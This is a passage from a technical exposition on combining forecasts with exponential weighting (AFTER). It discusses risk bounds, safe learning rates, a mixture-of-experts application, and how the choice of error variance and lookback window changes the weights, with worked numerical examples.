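where $\hat y_t$ is the combined forecast. The bracket adds the variance of the noise to the largest possible spread of the mixture around $m_t$, in units of the noise variance. This is why both conditions are necessary for the argument: if either the gaps or the scale estimates could grow without limit, the multiplier could too.

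The multiplier can be large. Suppose gaps can reach three standard deviations and every scale estimate is exactly right. Then $\tau = 9$, $\xi = 1$ and the multiplier is 22. With ten candidates and 100 periods, the penalty is $22 \times 0.023 = 0.51$, and the best candidate's average squared gap is multiplied by 11. If that gap is 0.1, the combined forecast's average squared gap is guaranteed to be at most 1.6. This is a weak guarantee, since with a noise variance of 1 it allows an MSE of up to 2.6, compared with 1.1 for the best candidate. Over 10,000 periods, however, the penalty falls to 0.005. The theorems are more informative about how quickly the penalty disappears than about its size when there are few periods.

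Some very common models break the first condition. Cheng and colleagues point out that it excludes the first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus a shock. Suppose the true fraction is 0.9 and a candidate uses 0.5. Its gap is then 0.4 times the latest value, which has no upper limit when the shocks are normal. The same problem arises in a random walk, where the series tends to wander further from its starting point over time, so even a small error in the fraction eventually produces a large gap. Extreme outcomes do not themselves violate the condition, because it limits the forecasts and the conditional mean but not the noise. A forecaster who knows a range that contains the conditional mean can satisfy the condition by capping the forecasts to that range.

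The limits on the scale estimates fail when volatility can jump. If the noise suddenly becomes ten times as large, an estimate from past errors is only a tenth of the true scale. Many models of financial returns allow the variance to rise without limit, so no fixed $\xi$ is small enough for them.

Giraud, Roueff and Sanchez-Perez (2014), in *Aggregation of predictors for nonstationary sub-linear processes and online adaptive forecasting*, removed the need for bounded gaps. They let a candidate's forecast be as large as a weighted sum of past absolute values, which covers autoregressions, including ones whose coefficients drift. When the noise has light tails, their penalty is of the order of $\ln N\,(\ln T)^2/T$ for $N$ candidates and $T$ periods, so the extra generality raises the penalty by a factor of about $(\ln T)^2$. To adapt to an unknown speed of drift, they then combined autoregressive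 forecasts tuned to different speeds. The combined forecast achieves the best possible rate for such series.

### Which learning rates are safe?

Online learning offers another kind of guarantee, a bound on regret, which is the total squared error of the combined forecast minus that of the best candidate. Such a bound typically holds for every sequence of outcomes within a given range, so it needs no assumptions about noise or a conditional mean.

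For squared error the proof uses the same cancellation as Yang's, plus one fact about the curve $\exp(-\eta e^2)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The curve bends downwards for errors with $e^2 \le 1/(2\eta)$. If no candidate's error ever exceeds $B$ in size, every learning rate up to $1/(2B^2)$ keeps all the errors in that region. There, the curve's height at the average error is at least the average of its heights at the separate errors, so the combined error $e_t$ satisfies

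$$
\exp(-\eta e_t^2)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_{i,t}\exp(-\eta e_{i,t}^2).
$$

Multiplying over the periods and taking logarithms, as before, gives

$$
\sum_t e_t^2\;\le\;\min_i\sum_t e_{i,t}^2+\frac{\ln N}{\eta}.
$$

At the highest safe rate, the total penalty is $2B^2\ln N$. It is added to the best candidate's total squared error, which is not multiplied by anything, and it does not grow with time. With five candidates and errors no larger than 3, the penalty is about 29, whether there are 100 periods or 1,000. The worst-case learning rate described in the previous section works for any convex loss, so it does not use the curvature of squared error, and it guarantees only a regret of at most about 81 over 100 periods and about 255 over 1,000.

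AFTER's learning rate is $1/(2v)$, so the safe range is $v \ge B^2$. The variance $v$ must therefore be at least the largest possible squared error, not just the average squared error. If the errors have a variance of 1 but can reach 3, $v$ must be at least 9.

According to *Forecasting Distributions with Experts Advice* (Sancetta, 2005), worst-case bounds are useful for studying combinations when the data are nonstationary and there is no unique best model. These bounds can also give information about expected error. *Fast Learning Rates Through Aggregation* (2009) explains that, for a procedure that picks at random from the sequence of predictions, the expected risk is proportional to the expected cumulative loss.

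Normal noise is unbounded, so no finite $B$ exists for it. But a forecaster who assumes something about the noise can average over it, and the limit then depends on the noise's variance instead of its extremes. Giraud and colleagues report that Olivier Catoni and Yang both proved results of this kind in 2004. A small constant learning rate is enough if the noise is bounded, or if the noise has light tails and the candidates stay within a fixed distance of the conditional mean.

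For normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and gaps never larger than $A$, the limit is easy to work out. Compare each candidate's squared error with the combined forecast's, average the resulting exponential over the noise, and find when it bends downwards as a function of the candidate's forecast. It does so over the whole permitted range if

$$
\eta\le\frac{1}{2(\sigma^2+A^2)},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad v\ge\sigma^2+A^2 .
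$$

The expected total penalty is then $2(\sigma^2+A^2)\ln N$, again with no multiplier on the best candidate's error. In the earlier example, with ten candidates, 100 periods, a noise variance of 1 and gaps of up to 3, $v$ is 10 and the penalty is 0.46 per period. If the best candidate's average squared gap is 0.1, the guarantee for the combined forecast is 0.56 instead of 1.6. AFTER's usual choice, $v=\sigma^2$, is too small for this argument unless the gaps are zero. A forecaster can therefore get a stronger guarantee by using a variance larger than the noise variance, although the weights then respond more slowly.

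In their 2006 work on regression, Gilbert Leung and Andrew Barron obtained a limit that does not depend on the gaps, but for a different problem, in which the statistician sees all the outcomes at once and estimates the conditional means at those same points. For normal noise with known variance and a fixed list of candidates, the learning rate $\eta$ can be as high as $1/(4\sigma^2)$, which corresponds to $v = 2\sigma^2$. This is the limit because averaging reduces squared error by the weighted spread of the candidates around their average, but computing the weights from the same noisy outcomes adds $4\eta\sigma^2$ times that spread. The two effects balance at $\eta = 1/(4\sigma^2)$. At AFTER's usual rate of $1/(2\sigma^2)$, the added error is twice the reduction.

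| Setting | Smallest safe variance | Total penalty | Penalty for ten candidates, with $B=3$, $\sigma^2=1$, $A=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence, errors at most $B$ | $B^2$ | $2B^2\ln N$ | 41.4 |
| Forecasting with normal noise, gaps at most $A$ | $\sigma^2+A^2$ | $2(\sigma^2+A^2)\ln N$ | 9.2 |
| Regression with normal noise, all outcomes seen at once | $2\sigma^2$ | $4\sigma^2\ln N$ | 9.2 |

*Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting* (2011) extends this approach to candidates that are themselves linear functions of the outcomes, and credits Leung and Barron with the original bound for one important case. *Local Risk Bounds for Statistical Aggregation* (2023) sharpens their result for normal noise. It also notes that the error of exponential weighting can exceed its expected value by more than it would with the best methods, so a bound on expected error doesn't guarantee a small error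 on any single record.

All these limits apply to light-tailed or bounded errors. Giraud and colleagues found that heavier tails require a lower learning rate, because past errors are then weaker evidence of which candidate is better.

### The price of trying to beat the best candidate

Everything so far concerns combining for adaptation. Qian and colleagues define adaptation and improvement by their target risk, where risk is the expected sum of squared forecast errors. Combining for adaptation targets the lowest risk among the candidates themselves, while combining for improvement targets the lowest risk among all linear combinations of them. The second target is never higher than the first, since using one candidate alone is also a linear combination. Because the definitions describe only a method's goal, a combination designed for adaptation may still beat every candidate.

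The more ambitious target is harder to reach because the forecaster has to find good weights as well as good candidates. Suppose the forecaster treats each possible blend as a new candidate and runs AFTER on the blends. Ten candidates with weights in steps of 0.1 make 92,378 blends, so the penalty over 100 periods rises from $\ln(10)/100 = 0.023$ to $\ln(92{,}378)/100 = 0.114$. A longer record justifies a finer grid of weights, which adds more blends.

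Yang, in *Aggregating regression procedures to improve performance*, used this device to calculate the price for regression with independent observations. He allowed negative weights but required their absolute values to sum to at most one. For $M$ candidates and $n$ observations, and ignoring constant factors, the prices are:

| Target | Number of candidates | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Best single candidate | any | $\ln(M)/n$ |
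| Best linear combination | $M<\sqrt n$ | $M\ln(1+n/M)/n$ |
| Best linear combination | $M\ge\sqrt n$ | $\ln(M)/\sqrt{n\ln n}$ |

With five candidates and 100 observations, the formulas give a penalty of 0.016 for targeting the best single candidate and 0.15 for targeting the best linear combination. The penalty for targeting the best linear combination at first grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates. Beyond $\sqrt n$ candidates it grows much more slowly, because the limit on the sum of the weights allows only a few large weights.

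These penalties partly reflect limits that apply to any method. *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights* (2013) cites a general lower bound of order $\ln(M)/n$ for matching the best candidate. For matching the best linear combination, Yang proved that no method can achieve a better rate across all bounded regression functions when the number of candidates grows faster than $\sqrt n$. With fewer candidates, another method could improve the rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

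Whether it is worth trying to improve on the best candidate depends on how much there is to gain. For the two equally good forecasts in the first section, whose average lowers the MSE from 1 to 0.75, a grid of 11 blends adds a penalty of only $\ln(11)/100 = 0.024$ over 100 periods, and even several times that is small compared with the possible gain of 0.25. But if one candidate already uses all the information in the others, blending adds the penalty without any gain. Yang's 2004 paper on forecasting likewise concludes that indiscriminate combining can make forecasts dramatically worse because the best weights are so hard to estimate.

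The forecaster usually does not know which situation applies, so Yang built three combinations and then combined them. The first targets the best single candidate, the second the best linear combination, and the third a good combination of only a few candidates. Giving each a starting weight of one third adds a penalty of order $\ln(3)/n$, or about 0.011 for 100 observations, and the final combination performs as well as the best of the three up to a constant factor. The multi-level AFTER described in the previous section follows the same principle.

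Searching for small combinations can greatly reduce the error added by combining when only a few candidates matter. With 50 candidates and 10,000 observations, Yang's formulas give an added error of about 0.027 for combining all 50. Finding and combining the best three adds about 0.0034, including the error from choosing among 19,600 possible trios. However, Yang acknowledged that his grid of blends requires so much computation that it is hard to use in practice. The result is mainly evidence that one method can serve both purposes.

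### A use in the theory of neural networks

The same reasoning appears in the 2026 analysis of mixture-of-experts models by He and colleagues. In such a model, a router sets the weight of each subnetwork, or expert, separately for each input, whereas AFTER gives a candidate the same weight whatever the input. Training a router is also hard to analyse because its error surface can have many local minima.

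He and colleagues avoid that difficulty by replacing the router's continuous settings with a finite grid. Each grid setting, together with the current experts, produces one candidate forecast. They use one part of the data to start training the experts, another to estimate each candidate's error scale, and the rest to run AFTER over the grid. The experts can keep learning throughout because Yang's argument does not depend on how a candidate produces its forecasts. As usual, the experts and the target function must stay within fixed limits, and the procedure clips the scale estimates to a known range.

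Their bound on the squared error is a constant times the sum of three quantities. One is the error that would remain with ideal experts and the best router, and another is the error from experts that are still learning. The remaining one is the price of finding the router. For $M$ routed experts and inputs with $d$ dimensions, it is

$$
\frac{Md}{n}\ln(Mdn).
$$

With eight experts, ten input dimensions and 100,000 observations, this is about 0.013. He and colleagues compare it with a standard analysis of choosing the router that best fits the data, which gives a bound of the order of its square root, or about 0.11. They also cover routers that use only the few highest-scoring experts for each input, as many large language models do. Their bound for these routers has an extra logarithmic term, because a small change in the router's settings can abruptly change which experts it selects.

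Yang's penalty depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it stays small even for such a large grid. The router in this example has 77 free parameters, so even ten values for each would produce $10^{77}$ candidates. The logarithm of that number is only 177, which is small compared with 100,000 observations. No computer could update that many weights, and He and colleagues present the procedure as a theoretical benchmark, not as a way to train real models.

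## How does the choice of error variance change the weights?

Part of the penalty in Yang's bound comes from errors in the scale estimates, and these scales can be estimated in many ways. In published work on AFTER, the number that divides a candidate's squared errors may be a variance estimated from its whole record, a variance estimated from its last 24 errors, or 1. The choice can change the weights greatly. If one forecast's errors are twice as large as another's over 24 periods, one published choice gives the better forecast about two thirds of the weight, and another gives it more than 99.9999%.

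### The choices

The forecaster has to settle five things:

- Whose errors to use. A common variance is one number that divides every candidate's squared errors. An own variance comes from a single candidate's errors and applies only to that candidate.
- How much of the record to use. A full-history estimate counts all past errors equally, and a rolling estimate counts only a fixed number of recent ones. An exponentially weighted estimate multiplies each error's influence by a discount factor every period. A fixed variance uses no errors at all.
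- Whether to centre the errors. A centred variance measures the scatter around the candidate's own mean error, so it leaves out bias. An uncentred variance is the average squared error, which is the MSE.
- Whether to set a floor, a minimum below which the estimate cannot fall.
- Whether to keep the estimate that was current when each error occurred, or to divide the whole record by today's estimate.

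Cheng and colleagues use each candidate's full history because they assume the errors are independent and have the same distribution. Zhao uses a limited window because he simulates forecasters whose accuracy changes. Jinjun Liu and Ming-Yen Cheng compare three variants of AFTER in *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals*, where it is one of several baselines for combining forecasts of US Treasury yields. They call the variant with a fixed variance of 1 the homoskedastic case, meaning the error variance is constant.

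| Source | Variance | Errors in the estimate | Centred? | How it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | own | all earlier ones | yes | stepwise |
| Zhao | own | last 24 or 60 | no | one update per period |
| Liu and Cheng, "Rolling" | own | last 24 | yes | one current value |
| Liu and Cheng, "EWMA" | own | last 24, discounted | not specified | one current value |
| Liu and Cheng, "Simplified" | fixed at 1 | none | | one constant value |

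### One variance for the whole record

The last column of the table turns out to matter most. Liu and Cheng give the weight of candidate $i$ as

$$
w_{i,t}\;\propto\; v_{i,t}^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2v_{i,t}}\sum_{r=t-R}^{t-1}e_{i,r}^2\right),
$$

where $R$ is 24 months and $v_{i,t}$ is the current variance estimate. This is the single-variance formula. They cite Yang's 2004 paper for it, but it differs from the stepwise formula, which over the same window and with equal starting weights is

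$$
w_{i,t}\;\propto\;\prod_{r=t-R}^{t-1} v_{i,r}^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{e_{i,r}^2}{2v_{i,r}}\right).
$$

The stepwise formula has 24 leading factors, one for each error, while the single-variance formula has one. The stepwise formula also scales each error by an estimate made beforehand, whereas the single-variance formula scales all the errors by an estimate calculated from those same errors. If all the forecasts share a fixed variance, neither difference affects the weights, because the leading factors cancel and the exponents are the same. If each forecast has its own variance, the two formulas can give very different weights. The calculations below follow from the formula as printed, and Liu and Cheng do not report them.

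Suppose forecasts A and B have unbiased errors over 24 periods, with root mean squared errors of 1 and 2. Their squared errors then sum to 24 and 96. The rules are easiest to compare by the log weight ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's. It is zero when the weights are equal, and each increase of one multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by about 2.7.

With a variance of 1, the log weight ratio is $(96-24)/2 = 36$. With a common variance of 2.5, the average of the two MSEs, it is $72/5 = 14.4$. With separate variances of 1 for A and 4 for B throughout, the stepwise formula gives $24\times\tfrac12\ln 4 = 16.6$.

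With the same own variances, the single-variance formula gives a log weight ratio of only 0.69, or weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Dividing each candidate's sum of squared errors by twice its variance gives 12 for both A (sum 24) and B (sum 96). Because each variance is the candidate's own mean squared error, this result would be the same for any candidate, however poor. Only the single leading factor differs between candidates, so each weight is inversely proportional to the candidate's root MSE.

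The next table adds a more typical pair of candidates, with MSEs of 1.0 and 1.2. The calculations assume that each candidate's variance estimate equals its MSE in every period.

| Rule | Log weight ratio, MSEs 1 and 4 | A's weight | Log weight ratio, MSEs 1.0 and 1.2 | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed variance of 1 | 36 | above 0.999999 | 2.40 | 0.917 |
| Common variance, average of the MSEs | 14.4 | above 0.999999 | 2.18 | 0.899 |
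| Own variances, stepwise formula | 16.6 | above 0.999999 | 2.19 | 0.899 |
| Own variances, single-variance formula | 0.69 | 0.667 | 0.09 | 0.523 |
| Fixed variance of 1, units ten times larger | 0.36 | 0.589 | 0.024 | 0.506 |

For the closer pair, the first three rules give nearly the same weights, so it makes little difference whether we use a common variance or each candidate's own variance when the candidates are similar. The single-variance formula with each candidate's own variance is almost a simple average.

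If the MSEs stay at 1 and 4 for 240 periods and the window covers all of them, the single-variance formula still gives A a weight of 2/3, while the log weight ratio from the stepwise formula grows to 166. In terms of Stock and Watson's power $k$, the stepwise formula with constant own variances raises each MSE to half the number of periods before inverting it, so the power is 12 for 24 periods. The single-variance formula with an uncentred rolling variance always uses a power of one half, below the 1 used by Bates and Granger.

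Liu and Cheng also include weights inversely proportional to the rolling root MSE as a separate scheme in their comparison. Their "Rolling" version of AFTER differs from this scheme only because it centres the errors, which removes each candidate's mean error from its variance. With uncentred variances, the two schemes would be identical.

Weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B can give a lower MSE than A alone. If the two forecasts' errors are independent, the combined MSE is 0.89, compared with 1 for A and 0.80 for the best possible weights. If the correlation between the errors exceeds 0.125, the combination is worse than A alone. Suppose that A is the best possible forecast and that B's errors contain the same unavoidable noise plus mistakes of B's own. The correlation is then 0.5, and the combined MSE stays at 1.33 however long the record is.

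Under Yang's bound, the avoidable part of the error should shrink towards zero if one candidate is perfect and has an accurate variance estimate. The single-variance formula does not have that property when it uses each candidate's own rolling variance. It can be defended as a cautious way to let errors cancel, but inverse root-MSE weighting is simpler and is a better description of what the formula does.

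### Common or own variances

Cheng and colleagues' bound requires every candidate to estimate the same noise scale. But a candidate's own error variance also includes its avoidable errors, so using it as the estimate overstates the noise for a poor forecaster.

In the example with A and B, let the noise variance be 1 and suppose A always forecasts the conditional mean. B's MSE of 4 then consists of 1 from the noise and 3 from its average squared gap from that mean. If both candidates use the true noise variance, the divergence formula from the previous section gives B a penalty of $3/2 = 1.5$ per period. If B instead uses its own standard deviation of 2, the penalty is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Over 24 periods these add up to 36 and 16.6, the two values in the table. Using its own variance therefore slows a poor candidate's loss of weight, and the effect grows with the difference in accuracy. At an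 MSE ratio of 100, the penalty per period is 2.3 with own variances and 49.5 when both candidates use the better one's variance.

An advantage of a common variance is that only differences in squared error change the weights. A common variance also fits the stronger guarantee from the previous section, which requires one constant variance of at least the noise variance plus the largest squared gap. If B's gap is always $\sqrt3$, the smallest variance allowed is 4. The log weight ratio is then 9, so A has about 8,100 times as much weight as B. This log ratio is smaller than 36 or 16.6, but the weight still shifts to A quickly.

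The common value is hard to choose. Averaging the candidates' MSEs works in the example, but it makes the weights of good forecasts depend on how bad the worst one is. If the forecaster adds a third candidate with an MSE of 100, it gets practically no weight, but it raises the average MSE to 35. The log weight ratio between A and B then falls from 14.4 to 1.03, and B's weight rises from less than a millionth to 0.26. Using the lowest MSE in the pool avoids this problem, and so does using the median if most of the candidates are reasonable. When each candidate has its own variance, the ratio between A and B does not depend on the rest of the pool.

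Dividing the whole record by the current variance can also mislead if the common variance changes over time. Suppose A has built up its advantage of 72 squared-error units in a calm period, when the common variance was 2.5. In a crisis, A and B then make identical large errors, and the current variance estimate rises to 10. Under the stepwise formula, the log weight ratio stays at 14.4 because the identical errors cancel. Dividing the whole record by the current variance lowers the ratio to 3.6 and raises B's weight to 0.027. This would be reasonable if the variance had been 10 all along and the earlier estimate was wrong. If the variance really changed, the calm-period errors were informative when they occurred and should not count for less because of a later crisis.

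### A variance of 1 depends on the units

Setting the variance to 1 avoids estimation and also avoids the cancellation, since the sum of squares is no longer divided by its own average. But the weights then depend on the units of measurement, as they did in the three-period example. If the forecaster records the errors of A and B in units ten times larger, the log weight ratio falls from 36 to 0.36, and A's weight falls from almost 1 to 0.59.

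This could easily happen with interest rates. Suppose two models forecast a yield with root MSEs of 0.20 and 0.25 percentage points over 24 months. With a variance of 1, the better model gets a weight of 0.57. If the forecaster records the same errors in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and keeps the variance at 1, the root MSEs become 20 and 25. The log weight ratio rises from 0.27 to 2,700, so the rule gives almost all the weight to the model with the lower past error.

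With a fixed variance, the same percentage difference in accuracy can also change the weights more for a volatile series than for a quiet one. Liu and Cheng combine forecasts separately for 15 maturities, from three months to thirty years, and some yields are more volatile than others. Suppose one model's root MSE is 10% higher than the other's in each of two maturities, at 0.11 versus 0.10 percentage points in a quiet maturity and 0.33 versus 0.30 in a volatile one. After 24 months, the better model has a weight of 0.506 in the quiet maturity and 0.556 in the volatile one. The errors are three times as large in the volatile maturity, so the log weight ratio is nine times as large.

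When errors are this small, a variance of 1 makes AFTER a slightly adjusted simple average. It may forecast well, but mostly because of the simple averaging. A fixed value is easier to defend if the forecaster first divides all the errors by a typical error size, such as the root MSE of a benchmark forecast during the burn-in. A variance of 1 then corresponds to errors as large as the benchmark's, whatever the units. A fixed value is also defensible when the forecaster knows how large the errors can be and chooses the value to satisfy one of the guarantees for a common fixed variance.

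### Centring and steady bias

Each candidate's own error variance adjusts to the units automatically, but centring that variance on the candidate's mean error creates a problem for biased candidates. Suppose candidate C's forecasts are too low by 0.5 on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1 around that mean, so its MSE is $0.25+0.01=0.26$. Candidate A is unbiased with an MSE of 1, as before. C is much more accurate than A, and adding 0.5 to its forecasts would make it more accurate still.

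In the single-variance formula, a centred variance $s_i^2$ with the usual divisor of $R-1$ gives

$$
\frac{1}{2s_i^2}\sum_r e_{i,r}^2=\frac{R-1}{2}+\frac{R}{2}\left(\frac{\bar e_i}{s_i}\right)^2,
$$

where $\bar e_i$ is the mean error. The first term is 11.5 for every candidate, so it cancels. The second depends on the size of the bias relative to the scatter. For C it is $12\times 25=300$, because the bias is five times the standard deviation. C gets back only 2.3 of this from its leading factor. A therefore wins by 297.7 on the logarithmic scale, and the ratio of the weights has 130 digits.

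The stepwise formula doesn't solve this problem. If it uses the centred variance of 0.01 for C in every period, C's average squared error of 0.26 lowers its log weight by 13 per period, and the leading factor raises it by only 2.3. After 24 periods, A's log weight is still 245 higher than C's. With an uncentred variance, C's log weight is higher than A's by 16.2 under the stepwise formula and by 0.67 under the single-variance formula. With a common variance of 1, C's is higher by 8.9.

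A more moderate bias can also matter. If candidate D has a bias of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, its MSE is 1, the same as A's. The single-variance formula with centred variances gives A about 680 times as much weight as D, and the stepwise formula gives A about four times as much. Both ratios should be close to 1 if the aim is to minimise squared error.

Even an unbiased candidate can lose weight, because its mean error over 24 periods will not be exactly zero. The last term of the equation is half the square of the ordinary $t$-statistic for a zero mean. With normal errors, an unbiased candidate's statistic exceeds 2.07 in absolute value about one time in twenty, which cuts its weight to less than an eighth of what it would have been with a mean error of exactly zero. Accuracy has little influence in this formula, because doubling a candidate's root MSE only halves its weight. Chance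 differences in mean error can therefore easily decide the ranking.

One reason people centre the variance is that most software centres a sample standard deviation by default. There is also a theoretical argument for centring. A candidate's constant bias is part of its gap, so a centred variance is a better estimate of the noise. The problem arises when centring is combined with a separate variance for each candidate. C's estimate of the noise is then accurate and small, while A's estimate includes all of its larger errors, so A loses much less weight for them. If both candidates used C's estimate, C would get much more weight than A.

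Centred own variances make sense if the forecaster also removes the bias, for example by subtracting each candidate's past mean error before combining, provided the bias is stable enough to estimate. C's corrected forecasts would then have an MSE close to 0.01, which would match the centred variance. Without this correction, an uncentred variance is the safer choice. Zhao uses one in his simulations, several of which include biased forecasters.

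### How a worsening forecast can gain weight

The "EWMA" variant uses an exponentially weighted average, in which recent errors count more. With an uncentred variance it is

$$
v_{i,t}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{R}\delta^{\,k-1}e_{i,t-k}^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{R}\delta^{\,k-1}},\qquad \delta=\frac{S-1}{S+1},
$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor and $S$ is called the span. Liu and Cheng set the span to 20, so the discount factor is 19/21, or about 0.905, and an error's influence halves about every seven months. The last four of the 24 errors make up 36% of the estimate, compared with 17% in a plain average.

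One would expect this variant to react faster when a forecast gets worse. In the single-variance formula it can do the opposite. Suppose candidate E has a squared error of 1 in each of the first 20 periods and 4 in each of the last 4, while candidate F stays at 1 throughout. E's squared errors sum to 36 and F's to 24. The exponentially weighted variance is 1 for F, but for E it is

$$
1+3\times0.363=2.09 .
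$$

E's exponent is therefore $-36/(2\times2.09)=-8.62$, and its leading factor subtracts another 0.37, for a total of −8.99. F's total is −12. E, which has just become worse, gets 20 times as much weight as F.

The formula divides a plain sum by a discounted average, so the exponent is twelve times the ratio of the plain average to the discounted average. If recent errors are unusually large, the discounted average rises more than the plain one, and the ratio falls below 1. The leading factor has the opposite effect but is too weak to offset this.

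A larger deterioration in E's forecasts can make the weights worse. If E's last four errors are 10 instead of 2, its weight is about 90 times F's. E's errors would have to become about 1,100 times as large before F got more weight than E. The effect can also last. If E's squared errors stay at 4, E keeps the larger weight for 21 periods after the change, by which time nearly the whole window consists of its worse errors.

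The reverse happens to a forecast that improves. If one candidate's squared errors fall from 4 to 1 in the last four periods and another's stay at 4, the improved candidate gets only about a tenth of the other's weight.

These cases assume that only one candidate changes. Liu and Cheng combine ten versions of the same random forest, or ten versions of one yield-curve model, so the errors of all ten probably rise and fall together. This limits the harm the reversal can do, and their three variants gave fairly similar results on Treasury yields. In a pool of unrelated models or human forecasters, relative accuracy is more likely to change, and there is little reason to use this variance in the single-variance formula.

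### Why the stepwise formula avoids the reversal

To see what has gone wrong, suppose a candidate has an MSE of $M$ over $R$ periods and the forecaster can choose any variance $v$ for it. With one leading factor per period, the logarithm of its weight, before rescaling, is

$$
-\frac R2\left(\ln v+\frac{M}{v}\right).
$$

A candidate's weight is highest when $v=M$. A variance estimate larger than $M$ makes the errors count for less, but the leading factors lower the weight by more than this raises it.

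With only one leading factor, the logarithm is

$$
-\frac12\left(\ln v+\frac{RM}{v}\right),
$$

which is highest when $v=RM$. With 24 periods, a candidate therefore does best if its variance estimate is 24 times too high. Compared with a correct estimate, this multiplies its weight by about 20,000. The worsening forecast gains weight because its recent errors push its variance estimate above its average squared error, in the direction that this formula favours.

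Restoring the missing leading factors is enough to correct the example. If E keeps its exponentially weighted variance of 2.09 but has 24 leading factors, F gets about 230 times as much weight as E. The stepwise formula also scales each error by a variance estimated before that error occurred. When E's squared error first jumps to 4, its variance estimate is still 1, so E is penalized for the full increase. The estimate then rises to 1.31, 1.60 and 1.86 before the next three errors. If the squared errors before the window were also 1, F ends with about 93 times as much weight as E. For the improving forecast, the stepwise formula gives the improved candidate about five times the weight of the one that did not improve.

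Exponentially weighted variances can therefore be used with AFTER, provided that each period's term keeps the variance estimate made for that period. This requires no more computation, since the forecaster only has to store a running total for each candidate and add one term to it per period.

Even so, when candidates have their own changing variances, the stepwise formula can give more weight to one with a higher MSE. For example, one candidate might have an MSE of 0.2 in 12 calm periods and 2 in 12 turbulent ones, with variance estimates that follow these changes exactly. Its overall MSE is 1.1. Another candidate has an MSE of 1 in every period and a correct constant variance. The first candidate gets about 240 times as much weight because the size of its errors was more predictable. This suits a forecaster who wants a good density for the outcome, but one who cares only about the squared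 error of a point forecast has a reason to prefer a common variance.

### How much history the variance needs

A variance estimated from few errors is noisy, and the noise does harm even with the stepwise formula. Underestimating the variance does more harm than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true variance is 1, an estimate of 0.4 lowers the expected logarithm of the density by 0.29 per period, while an estimate of 1.6 lowers it by only 0.05. This is why Cheng and colleagues need only a lower limit on the scale estimates for their bound on densities.

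For independent normal errors with mean zero, the average cost of using an uncentred estimate from $m$ errors instead of the true variance works out as follows:

| Errors in the estimate | Average cost per period | Cost over 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.227 | 22.7 |
| 24 | 0.024 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Full history, starting with 24 | falls from 0.024 to 0.004 | 0.9 |

Over 100 periods, estimating the error variance from a rolling window of 24 periods adds a penalty about as large as that of searching for the best of ten candidates, which is $\ln 10=2.3$. With a full history, the penalty per period keeps falling, so the total grows only logarithmically. If the error variance is constant, there is no reason to discard old errors when estimating it.

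A rolling estimate is noisier than a full-history estimate, but it is worth using when the variance changes. Suppose a candidate's error variance is 1 for 100 periods and then 4. After 24 more periods, a rolling estimate of the last 24 errors averages 4, but a full-history estimate averages only 1.58. Using 1.58 adds a loss of 0.30 per period, about twelve times the loss from the rolling estimate's noise. The loss is this large partly because the estimate is too low, and underestimates do more harm than overestimates. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which combines macroeconomic forecasts, describes the same tradeoff for inverse-MSE weights, where a long window reacts too slowly to changes and a short one overreacts to recent performance.

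An exponentially weighted estimate lies between the two. With a span of 20 and a limit of 24 errors, it is about as noisy as a plain average of 17 errors. A practical advantage is that a large error fades gradually, whereas a rolling-window estimate drops suddenly when the error leaves after 24 periods, even if nothing has happened to the forecasts that month.

Zhao's simulations suggest that the length of the variance window often makes little difference. In one experiment he combined five forecasters with constant biases between 0 and 1. AFTER's MSE was 1.366 times that of the simple average when he estimated variances from 24 errors, and 1.365 times when he used 60. In another, with 30 forecasters whose larger biases changed halfway through, the figures were 1.002 and 0.999. He attributes this to AFTER's recursive updating, which keeps old errors in the weights after they have left the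 variance window. Shortening the window therefore changes only how new errors are scaled. The noise variance was also constant in both experiments, so there was little change for a short window to capture.

Limiting the number of errors that count towards the weights is a separate decision from choosing the error variance. Liu and Cheng make both decisions at once when they use the single-variance formula, because they calculate the sum of squares and the variance from the same 24 months.

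### Setting a floor

Because underestimates do so much harm, it makes sense to guard against very small variances. Suppose a candidate's errors are typically about 1, but it makes five errors of about 0.1 in a row. The variance estimated from those five errors is 0.01. If the next error is 1, the exponential factor is $\exp(-50)$, and the candidate loses nearly all its weight after an error of typical size. A variance floor of 0.25 changes the factor to $\exp(-2)$, or about 0.14.

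Liu and Cheng use a floor of $10^{-6}$, or a standard deviation of 0.001. As with a fixed variance, the effect depends on the units. For yields in percentage points, 0.001 is a tenth of a basis point, so the floor would do little except prevent division by zero. For yields written as decimals, with 4% as 0.04, 0.001 is ten basis points, so the floor would be large enough to affect ordinary monthly forecasts.

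Reaching the floor would also change how the single-variance formula works. If one candidate has an MSE equal to the floor and another has an MSE a quarter as large, uncentred own variances without a floor would give the second candidate twice the weight of the first. With the floor, both have the same variance, so the cancellation no longer occurs and the second gets about 8,100 times the weight of the first.

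Setting the floor to a fraction of the median variance estimate across the candidates, such as a quarter, makes it independent of the data's units. If that median is close to the true noise variance, no candidate's scale estimate can fall below about half the true scale, which is the case where the constants in the bound by Cheng and colleagues are 2 and 4. The median must still be computed from a reasonable number of errors, so a burn-in is still necessary.

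## How many past errors should count?

The variance estimate determines how strongly each past error changes the weights, but the forecaster must also decide which past errors to count. The original AFTER method counts all of them, which works well while the same candidate stays best. If another candidate becomes more accurate, a long record of past errors can keep most of the weight on the old one for years.

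### Four ways to use the record

The options are easiest to compare if every candidate has the same starting weight and the same fixed variance $v$. The original rule then uses the full history:

$$
w_{i,t}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2v}\sum_{r=1}^{t-1}e_{i,r}^2\right).
$$

A lookback window keeps only the $R$ most recent errors:

$$
w_{i,t}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2v}\sum_{r=t-R}^{t-1}e_{i,r}^2\right).
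$$

A discount factor $\delta$ keeps every error but shrinks its influence each period:

$$
w_{i,t}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2v}\sum_{r=1}^{t-1}\delta^{\,t-1-r}e_{i,r}^2\right).
$$

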